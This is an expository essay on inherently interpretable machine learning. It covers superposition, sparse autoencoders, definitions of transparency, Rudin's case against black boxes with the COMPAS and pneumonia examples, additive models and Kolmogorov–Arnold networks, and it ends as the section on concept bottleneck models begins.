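# Inherently interpretable neural architectures as an alternative to explaining black boxes

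## What makes a network interpretable by construction

A neural network is interpretable by construction when the quantities that explain its output are the same quantities that produce it. Most networks in use are not built this way. Engineers train them to predict well, and researchers then use separate tools to work out what they compute, which yields a *post-hoc explanation*. Building interpretability into the model is an old practice for small statistical models but a recent one for networks large enough to write prose and code, and researchers do not yet agree on what would count as success for these networks.

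### What a network computes, and why it is hard to read

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Its basic unit, the *neuron*, multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes the outputs of an earlier one as its inputs. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the error on examples.

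Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, the *hidden state*, for each position in the text. Attention sublayers bring in information from other positions, and sublayers of ordinary neurons work on one position at a time. Each sublayer adds its result to the hidden state, which is therefore a running total. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the final vector *h* with a fixed vector *W<sub>y</sub>* for every token *y* in its vocabulary. The result, ℓ<sub>y</sub> = *h* · *W<sub>y</sub>*, is the token's *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability that *y* comes next.

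Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic, but nothing in it shows what the numbers stand for. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that each stand for one recognisable property of the input, or *feature*, seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The paper explains this through *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron values and letting the directions overlap.

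A network with two neurons can represent three features, such as "the text is French", "the text mentions a dog" and "the text contains a date", by assigning them directions in the plane at 120 degrees to each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature is read back by taking the dot product of the two neuron values with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

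| Features present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Read back (French, dog, date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| date | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and dog | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two units in this toy model have no ReLU of their own, so they can go negative. When one feature is present, recovery is exact because the overlap with the other two directions is negative and the ReLU applied during recovery sets it to zero. When two are present, both are recovered at half strength. When all three are present, the neurons have the same values as for an empty input, so no decoding method can tell the two cases apart. Neither neuron can be interpreted by itself. For example, a value of −0.5 on neuron A could mean a dog or a date.

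The arrangement works because features are usually rare. If each of the three is present on one input in a hundred, independently, then two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand. A network that gave each neuron to one feature and dropped the third would be wrong on one input in a hundred. Networks can learn this arrangement in training. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions, the networks kept only the two most important features as long as all five were usually present. Once each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

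It is less certain how much of this carries over to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Shi and colleagues show that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though nothing overlaps and no information is lost. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that overlap is not always noise, because a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that they reinforce each other. In trained language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, found early-layer neurons that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. The sum of three neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. This fits superposition, though the experiment did not try to show more features than neurons.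 Whatever the exact mechanism, entanglement makes networks harder to edit, because an edit aimed at one feature may change several (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

### Explaining a finished network

A *probe* is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a network's hidden states to predict some property, such as whether the text is French. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network depends on it. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron that detects French text, error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. If a network stores two rare features in one number, as the difference between them, a linear probe can account for at most half the variation in either, while a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

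*Input attribution* methods try to identify which parts of the input mattered. One family uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes by a tiny amount. But people usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as deleting a word, and the gradient predicts that only if the network is close to linear over the whole distance. The other family replaces a word with a blank or a random token and records the drop in the logit. If training never included such blanks, the drop may reflect how the network handles strange input more than how much the word mattered.

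*Sparse autoencoders* address superposition directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the hidden states of the first from a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once, in the hope that each unit captures one feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. They combined 3,200 random feature directions, a few common and most rare, into hidden states of 100 numbers each, and trained four leading designs on them. All four rebuilt the states fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but the best found only 43% of the true features, and the other three found 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

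The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they fixed at, or held close to, random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the trained ones, on an automatic measure of interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model through its features. The results undermine the usual scores but may not undermine the autoencoders as much. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found, using annotated images, that some measures distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, while other common measures do not.

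*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the company Guide Labs, most directly makes the case for building interpretable networks. Madsen and colleagues argue that standard training rewards only prediction, so it does nothing to encourage separable features or sensible responses to missing words, though post-hoc methods assume such structure. Guide Labs develops interpretable models and so has an interest in criticising the alternatives. Its claim is still moderate, since the report accepts that each post-hoc method can succeed in a given case and objects that nothing guarantees it.

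### Three senses of transparency

Saying what the alternative is turns out to be harder than saying what is wrong with the status quo. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept declaring models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he separated three senses of transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction.
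- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own. A node in a decision tree, for instance, might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training converges to a single solution; for deep networks there is no comparable guarantee.

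*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is plausible if algorithmic transparency means understanding how the model gets from input to output, as it does in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). But the claim fails under Lipton's definitions, because a person can simulate a network of a dozen neurons by hand even though its neurons may mean nothing and its training may be as poorly understood as that of a very large network.

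Lipton also noted that decomposability has a weakness, because the intuitive reading of a model's part can be wrong. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

### The computation-path test

Lipton's senses describe what a person can follow. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), uses a causal criterion instead. A method is intrinsic if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A probe is not intrinsic, because deleting it leaves the network's computation unchanged. A sparse autoencoder applied to a finished network is not intrinsic for the same reason.

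The test requires a component both to lie on the path to the output and to have a meaning. Any neuron in an ordinary network meets the first condition, since changing it can change the output, but it lacks a meaning. The boundary is not sharp, because some designs pass most of the prediction through named concepts and let the rest bypass them through a *side channel*, which preserves accuracy. Gao and colleagues still class these designs as intrinsic, while accepting that their explanations match the computation less fully.

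They sort the designs that pass into five families. *Functional transparency* makes the mathematical form itself readable. The classic case is the generalised additive model,

F(x) = f<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + …,

in which each input contributes through its own curve, and a person can plot the curves one by one. Neural versions replace each curve with a small network that receives only that input. The price is that inputs cannot interact, unless the designer adds terms for pairs, and the number of pairs grows fast. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks go further and put a learnable curve on every connection, but the survey cites work by Hou and colleagues (2025) that found them slow, unstable to train and often worse than standard networks as size grows.

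The other four families keep more of the ordinary network. *Concept alignment* forces internal variables to match ideas people can name. *Representational decomposability* splits the internal vector into parts that designers can inspect and change separately. *Explicit modularization* divides the network into subnetworks and adds a router that picks which ones handle each input. *Latent sparsity induction* keeps the architecture unchanged and pushes training towards few connections or few active units, as in weight-sparse transformers. Gao and colleagues allow the families to overlap, and several designs belong to more than one.

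### Guide Labs' five conditions

The most exact definition so far is the one Madsen and colleagues propose. It begins with *concepts*. A concept is a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a description that tells a person what the variable represents. The aim is to write the logit of any output token as a sum,

ℓ<sub>y</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> φ<sub>c</sub>(y) + ρ(y),

where φ<sub>c</sub>(y) is the contribution of concept *c* and ρ(y) is whatever no concept accounts for. A model is inherently interpretable, in their sense, if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

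1. *Nativeness*. The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*. The explanation predicts, in advance, what an intervention will do. If it credits "sports" with 2.0 of the logit for "goal", then switching the concept off should lower that logit by 2.0, give or take a stated tolerance ξ.
3. *Validity*. The interventions are of a kind that training covered. Blanking out a word is legitimate if the model trained on blanked-out words.
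4. *Interpretation*. The descriptions are accurate: the variable labelled "sports" encodes sports.
5. *Coverage*. The named variables account for at least a stated fraction ζ of the prediction, and the unexplained remainder is in plain view.

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up *causal faithfulness*, which concerns the variable and its effect. Interpretation and coverage make up *semantic faithfulness*, which concerns the words attached to the variable and how much of the output they account for. A model can have one without the other. Suppose the "sports" variable also carries information about a person's gender. Every prediction about the effect of switching it off may still be exactly right, even though the label is misleading. This is called *leakage*, and it is the best-known problem with models built on named concepts.

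The definition leaves the tolerance ξ and the fraction ζ as free parameters, so with ζ close to zero a model could qualify even if its concepts explained almost nothing. The guarantee also covers only particular questions, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

### Three hard cases

A linear model with 10,000 inputs computes its output as a sum of 10,000 products, all of them on the computation path. At ten seconds a product, a person would need about 28 hours to simulate one prediction, even though people often cite linear models as the standard of clarity. Lipton concluded that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The model is decomposable only if its inputs have plain meanings, which anonymous or heavily engineered inputs lack. Of the five conditions, it meets nativeness and agreement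 exactly, and its coverage is total, though this may take thousands of terms. Validity is less certain. If income and tax paid are both inputs, for example, setting income to zero and leaving the tax unchanged describes an applicant who appears in no training set.

In a balanced decision tree with a million leaves, any single input passes through about 20 yes-or-no questions on its way to a leaf, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. A rejected loan applicant can therefore receive a complete and exact account of the decision on half a page. But the whole tree has about two million nodes, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton noted that simulatability splits here into two notions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. Researchers who want both kinds keep trees small, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026)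 does by capping their depth. A computer can quickly check all million leaves for a forbidden rule, such as refusing people who live in a certain district, but a person could not do this by reading the tree.

For language models, the most important case is a transformer in which only the last layer is readable. Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs built to its own definition, is an example. A layer of concepts, holding 4% of the parameters, sits between the transformer and the final step that produces the logits. The model computes each logit as the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a reported remainder. The earlier layers, which determine which concepts to activate, are as opaque as in any other transformer. A reader can therefore see which concepts made a word likely, but not why the network treated a passage as being about sports. The model as a whole is not transparent in either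 of Lipton's first two senses.

The last step of an ordinary transformer is also a sum, since the logit *h* · *W<sub>y</sub>* splits exactly into one contribution for each coordinate of the hidden state. These contributions are native, predict the effect of small edits perfectly, and cover the whole logit. They fail only on interpretation, because the coordinates have no accurate descriptions. Nearly all the added value of a last-layer design therefore comes from its labels, so the labels need the hardest testing.

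Interpretability by construction is a matter of degree and depends on the question being asked. A reader can fully trace how the million-leaf tree reaches its decision about one applicant, but cannot understand the tree's overall policy. The concept layer shows which concepts led the model to choose a word, but not how those concepts formed. Lipton's demand that anyone who calls a model interpretable first define the term still applies. Gao and colleagues report that the field still has no accepted measure of interpretability and relies on proxies such as sparsity or modularity, even though the units of a sparse network can remain polysemantic.

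## The argument for replacing black boxes instead of explaining them

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for readable models. She was writing about decisions on bail, parole, medical treatment and credit, where a wrong prediction can do someone serious harm. A black box, in her usage, is a function that people cannot follow because it is too complicated, or cannot inspect because its owner keeps it secret. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

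1. An explanation that disagrees with the model on some cases is wrong about the model on those cases.
2. An explanation that agreed with the model on every case could replace it, and nobody would need the black box.
3. A readable model need not be less accurate than a black box.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

A critic can resist each step, but most of the evidence bears on the third, which is an empirical claim.

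### Explanations that differ from the model, and explanations that do not

Most of the explanations Rudin had in mind are *surrogates*, simpler models that researchers fit to a black box's outputs. A surrogate that matches 90% of the outputs gives a false account of the other 10%, and a defendant cannot tell which group his case is in. A surrogate can also match the outputs without using the same variables as the black box. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its reporters fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that the scores depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these records, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce a score that was computed without it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does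 not use race.

One objection is that an explanation need not imitate the whole model. "You would have got the loan if you owed $1,000 less" can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running it. Rudin questions how useful such explanations are, because there are usually several such changes for each applicant, and which is easiest depends on circumstances the lender does not know. Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal units. Gao and colleagues accept that this gives more faithful accounts of single behaviours, though the accounts are hard to combine into a picture of the whole network. Even rough explanations can catch errors. Rudin grants that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed an x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs.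 The first premise is therefore true, but it is a stronger objection to using approximate explanations to justify a single decision than to using them to look for faults.

The second premise is almost trivially true of surrogates for the whole model, but it does not hold for explanations of a single decision. A decision tree with a million leaves can give a rejected loan applicant an exact half-page explanation, and that explanation could not replace the tree. The tree is itself a readable model, so the example does not directly support using black boxes, but it shows that an exact explanation can differ from the model it explains.

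### Why a simple and accurate model may exist

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule, and especially for structured data with meaningful variables. Her theoretical support is the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman coined the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after the film whose characters give conflicting accounts of one event. In the notation of *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), take a class of models *F*, a loss *L* that measures error, the best model *f*\* and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is then

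R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }.

If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong on at most 31%.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric reason why a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. If every complex model lies within a distance δ of some simple one, then any ball of radius δ in the space of models contains a simple model. If the Rashomon set has room for four such balls with centres at least 2δ apart, it contains at least four simple models.

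For example, suppose the complex models are all the numbers from 0 to 10 and the simple models are the whole numbers, so that every complex model is within 0.5 of a simple one. If every number from 3.1 to 7.4 fits the data well, four intervals of length 1 fit into that range, and it does contain four whole numbers (4, 5, 6 and 7). If only the numbers from 3.2 to 3.7 fit well, the range contains no whole numbers.

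Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Rashomon sets are large because of noise, meaning that the outcome is partly random even when all the inputs are known. Noise makes measured error vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models do worse on new data. Analysts respond by moving to simpler model classes, in which a larger fraction of the models perform about equally well. A quick test is to run several unrelated algorithms on the same data, since similar scores suggest a large set.

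Rudin had seen this in practice. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, a simpler linear model. The readable models also let power engineers spot mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman much the same in 2001. His models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed equally on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought Hoadley's case was an exception.

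The geometric argument proves that a simple model exists by assuming that simple models come close to complex ones, and this assumption is in doubt for hard problems. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), where Rudin's group developed the theory, states its results under assumptions of this kind. Even if a simple model exists, it may be very hard to find, because finding the best small model is computationally hard in the worst case. Rudin accepts that the search is hard, and much of her research is on search algorithms.

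### What the Rashomon set means for explanations

The same multiplicity weakens post-hoc explanation. Just as many models can fit a dataset, many surrogates can imitate a black box about equally well while relying on different variables, so choosing the closest match does not identify the variables the black box uses. This was the error in the inference about COMPAS and race. The black box is also only one of many possible models. Retraining it on a slightly different sample could produce one that is just as accurate but works differently, so even a perfect explanation of one black box is weak evidence about what drives the outcome in the world.

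Readable models share this last problem. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that different algorithms for fitting the same kind of readable model can find different patterns in the same data. An algorithm that favours few variables might leave out race and attribute its effect to postcode. A reader who checked the race variable would see no effect and be misled about bias, even though every number in the model accurately describes the computation.

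Rudin considers it an advantage to have many equally accurate models, because a domain expert can choose the one that makes the most sense. This is reasonable when the expert knows the subject well, but it also lets the expert choose the model that confirms what she already believed.

### Three rules against COMPAS

CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is an algorithm that learns lists of if–then rules. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), its developers, Rudin among them, ran it on the records that ProPublica had collected from Broward County, Florida. The list it found most often predicts whether a defendant will be charged with a new crime within two years:

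- If the person is aged 18–20 and male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

This looks like a rule of thumb, but it solves an optimisation problem. CORELS minimises

(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

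with λ set to 0.005 here. A rule earns its place only if it lowers the training error by half a percentage point, which is about 31 of the 6,217 people in a training set.

Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and discards beginnings that cannot lead to the best list. Any list that starts with certain rules makes at least the mistakes those rules make, and its score includes a penalty of λ for each of those rules. If these mistakes and penalties alone give a worse score than the best complete list found so far, CORELS drops every list with that beginning. For the Florida data, the search finishes in under a minute and proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data. The proof does not guarantee accuracy on new defendants.

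The developers tested the lists on the records of 6,907 people, training on nine tenths, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this ten times. The rule lists were right about 66.5% of the time and COMPAS about 66.0%, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. The accuracy of each varied by nearly two points between test sets, so the half-point difference means little. None of eight other algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, did statistically significantly better. Always predicting that a person would not be charged again would have been right 54% of the time. No method predicted reoffending well from these records, and according to the Rashomon argument, simple models should be about as accurate as complex ones on noisy problems like this.

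The comparison between CORELS and COMPAS is weak evidence that complexity does not improve accuracy. Rudin infers from COMPAS's documentation that it would be a readable model if its owner published it, so the comparison shows only that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. CORELS also had the advantage of training on records from the county where it was tested, whereas experts designed COMPAS by hand. The tests against random forests and support vector machines are better evidence about complexity.

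COMPAS is also vulnerable to typing errors because it requires more than 130 answers about each person. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

The short list may not be fair. Both CORELS and COMPAS had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones. When the developers of CORELS included race as an input, none of the best lists used it. Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so rules about age and prior offences flagged them more often. Readers can work this out from the rules and argue about whether a court should use them, whereas they would first have to guess what a secret score contains.

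### The asthma curve

Rule lists cut age into bands. The generalised additive model (GAM), F(x) = f<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), keeps the whole shape of each input's effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, F is the *log-odds*, and the probability is p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−F</sup>). Logistic regression is the special case in which every f<sub>i</sub> is a straight line.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted such a model to 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom had died. The model has one curve for each of its 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so positive values raise the predicted risk above the baseline and negative values lower it. The age curve stays at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at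 86.

The example below is an 86-year-old patient with asthma and a temperature above 41.5 °C. The baseline, age and fever values follow the published model. The size of the asthma term is assumed for illustration, and the remaining terms are set to their averages.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline f<sub>0</sub> | −2.197 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 |
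| Asthma | −0.30 |
| All other terms | 0 |
| Total | −1.147 |

The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.147</sup>), or about 24%. Without asthma, the total would be −0.847 and the probability would be 30%. The model therefore predicts a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for a patient with asthma, which makes no medical sense.

The pattern was real, however. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model was meant for deciding who could safely be treated at home, so rating people with asthma as low-risk could have denied them the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

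Researchers had encountered the problem in the 1990s, when a rule-learning program trained on pneumonia data produced the rule "asthma lowers risk." Neural networks were the most accurate models in that project, and they had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the networks without that input, but it had no way to know what else was wrong with them, so it chose logistic regression.

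The additive model's curves justified the worry, showing that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, probably because such patients get care earlier. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the 1990s network had also learned the chest-pain pattern, though nobody noticed at the time.

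Once doctors see such a curve, they can set it to zero or redraw it. Removing the asthma term raises the predicted risk for the patient above from 24% to 30%, and changing it to +0.30 gives 37%. Caruana (2022) noted that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

Using additive models did not reduce accuracy in this study. Caruana and colleagues measured the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with training data from nearly 196,000 patients.

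| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The neural networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which puts them roughly level with the best additive model.

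Someone with medical knowledge had to look at the asthma graph to recognize that its pattern was wrong. Checking every graph this way is feasible with 56 terms, but the readmission model has 4,456, and for that model Caruana and colleagues examined individual patients through the handful of terms that raised their risk most. Setting the asthma term to zero can also be an incomplete repair, because the terms for correlated inputs, such as chronic lung disease, may still carry part of the same pattern.

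Curves are harder to read when there are more than two possible outcomes. The model then has a separate set of curves for each outcome and computes probabilities by comparing the outcomes' scores. Adding the same curve to every outcome changes the graphs but not the probabilities, so the graph for one diagnosis can rise with age while the probability of that diagnosis falls. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) proposes rules the curves should satisfy so that people can read them correctly, and redraws the curves to fit those rules without changing the probabilities.

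### From additive curves to networks of curves

The curves in Caruana's model come from many small decision trees, each of which uses one input or one pair of inputs. *Neural additive models* use a small neural network for each curve instead. Gao and colleagues list GAMI-Net and NODE-GAM as examples, and a version of NODE-GAM includes pairs. Even if a network's weights are opaque, a person can draw its curve by feeding it every value of its input in turn. The model still adds the curves together, so it has the same limits as any other sum.

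Those limits can be severe. No sum f<sub>1</sub>(x) + f<sub>2</sub>(y) equals the product xy. In any such sum, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as the values at (0,1) and (1,0), whereas for the product the totals are 1 and 0. *Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (KANs) get round this by putting sums through further curves. They take their name from a theorem that any continuous function of *n* inputs on a bounded region has the form

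f(x) = Σ<sub>q</sub> Φ<sub>q</sub>( Σ<sub>p</sub> φ<sub>q,p</sub>(x<sub>p</sub>) ), with q from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n.

Every Φ and φ is a function of one number, so a person can plot it. The product xy needs only two of the outer curves, because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. A KAN learns the curve on each connection, and its neurons add the results. After training, researchers can prune a KAN and sometimes replace the remaining curves with standard functions to get a short formula.

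Readability declines as the number of inputs grows. With the 46 inputs of the pneumonia model, the theorem's form has 93 outer curves and 4,278 inner ones. The input to each outer curve is a sum of 46 transformed measurements. This sum has no established name, so a person can see the curve's shape without knowing what quantity it depends on. The theorem guarantees only that suitable curves exist, and they may be too jagged to learn or draw clearly. The poor results that Hou and colleagues obtained with larger KANs suggest that this problem also arises in practice. KANs look most promising for problems that have few inputs and can be described by a short formula.

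### Recent comparisons on tables of data

The third premise is now best supported for *explainable boosting machines*, a modern form of the additive model in Caruana's study. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), such a model scored 0.8430. The boosted-tree programs XGBoost and CatBoost scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, and an ordinary neural network scored 0.8432. TabICL, a *tabular foundation model* (a large pretrained network that takes the training table as part of its input), scored 0.8440. The additive model was no worse than any of nine alternatives, within a margin of 0.005 fixed in advance. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

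Credit scoring gave a similar result in 2018, when Fair Isaac asked contest entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead submitted an additive model that was as accurate as the black boxes, and won a prize.

Broader surveys mostly agree, but they leave gaps. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) evaluated readable models, focusing on additive ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a much larger study, describes their work as strong evidence against the trade-off. The larger study covers 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but compares them only with one another. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas did best at predicting quantities. There was no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes. Large Rashomon sets would produce this result, but it does not prove that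 they are the cause. Methods that search hard for small models took much longer to train, so readability can require extra computing time.

The choice of readable model greatly affects accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven datasets using macro F1, an accuracy measure averaged over classes, with 1 as a perfect score. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets but did far worse on three others, scoring 0.358 against 0.974 in the worst case. Single decision trees scored 0.932 on that dataset but were 0.19 behind XGBoost on another. XNNTab, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to obtain its features, was never more than 0.064 behind XGBoost. The comparison includes no additive model. XNNTab's developers class it as fully interpretable, but whether it is depends on how accurately people can describe the autoencoder's features.

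*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) introduces KernelICL, which replaces the last step of a tabular foundation model with a weighted average of known outcomes. A reader can therefore see which earlier cases determined a prediction and by how much. KernelICL averaged 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of TabICL. However, the weights depend on how similar two cases are, and an opaque network still computes that similarity.

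A simple model that is "nearly as good" as a complex one can still lack predictive power that matters for some decisions. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's older finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, and sensibly advises analysts to start with simple models and measure how much complex ones improve on them.

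### From equal accuracy to a duty

If a readable model is just as accurate as a black box, there are strong reasons to prefer it in courts and hospitals. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is and that many judges may not know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to allow for that omission. She proposes a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task.

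The stronger rule is hard to enforce because somebody has to look for the readable model. The seller of a black box has little reason to do so, since customers won't pay a licence fee for three rules about age and prior offences. Readable models also take more expert time to build, and Rudin concedes that the rule could drive companies out of useful work if governments applied it too broadly. The weaker rule avoids most of these problems and would produce the missing comparisons.

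Neither rule settles what to do when the black box really is better. Rudin wrote that she had never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but the 1990s pneumonia project may be one. On one of its datasets, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team gave up the extra accuracy because it could not rule out hidden errors like the asthma rule. A good additive model might have closed the gap, as it did on the other dataset, but the team did not have one at the time. The fourth step of the argument is secure when the third premise holds, but otherwise the choice requires weighing a measured loss of accuracy against the risk of undetected errors.

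### Inputs that people already understand

In nearly all of this evidence, the inputs were variables such as age, temperature, debt and prior offences, which people had defined and recorded long before any model used them. A curve or rule is readable because people understand its variable. An additive model of photographs would have a curve for the brightness of the pixel in row 120, column 45, but that curve would explain nothing, since the same pixel is part of a bird in one picture and part of the sky in the next. Words do have meanings, but a model that adds up one contribution per word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

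In a later essay, Rudin accepts that the Rashomon argument is weaker for vision and language. Very complex networks dominate both, and she calls them non-noisy problems because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That description fits language badly, since the preceding words seldom determine the next one. A better explanation of why simple models fail on text may be that they don't meet the argument's other condition, which is that simple models must come close to complex ones. No known class of short rules or single-input curves comes close to a large network when the inputs are raw words.

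Rudin had already suggested a partial answer for images in 2018. Her group's *prototype networks* compare patches of a new picture with patches from training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to name the species. They were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can read the sum, which is part of the model's actual computation. But a deep network still produces the numbers used to measure similarity, so a person can see that the model matched two heads but not which features made them match.

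## Concept bottleneck models and the leakage problem

A *concept bottleneck model* for photographs first converts pixels, which mean nothing to a reader individually, into named concepts such as "has a crest" or "has a red wing", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Researchers built systems like this for faces and animals in 2009, but networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design and tested it with modern networks.

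### Two functions and a two-part loss

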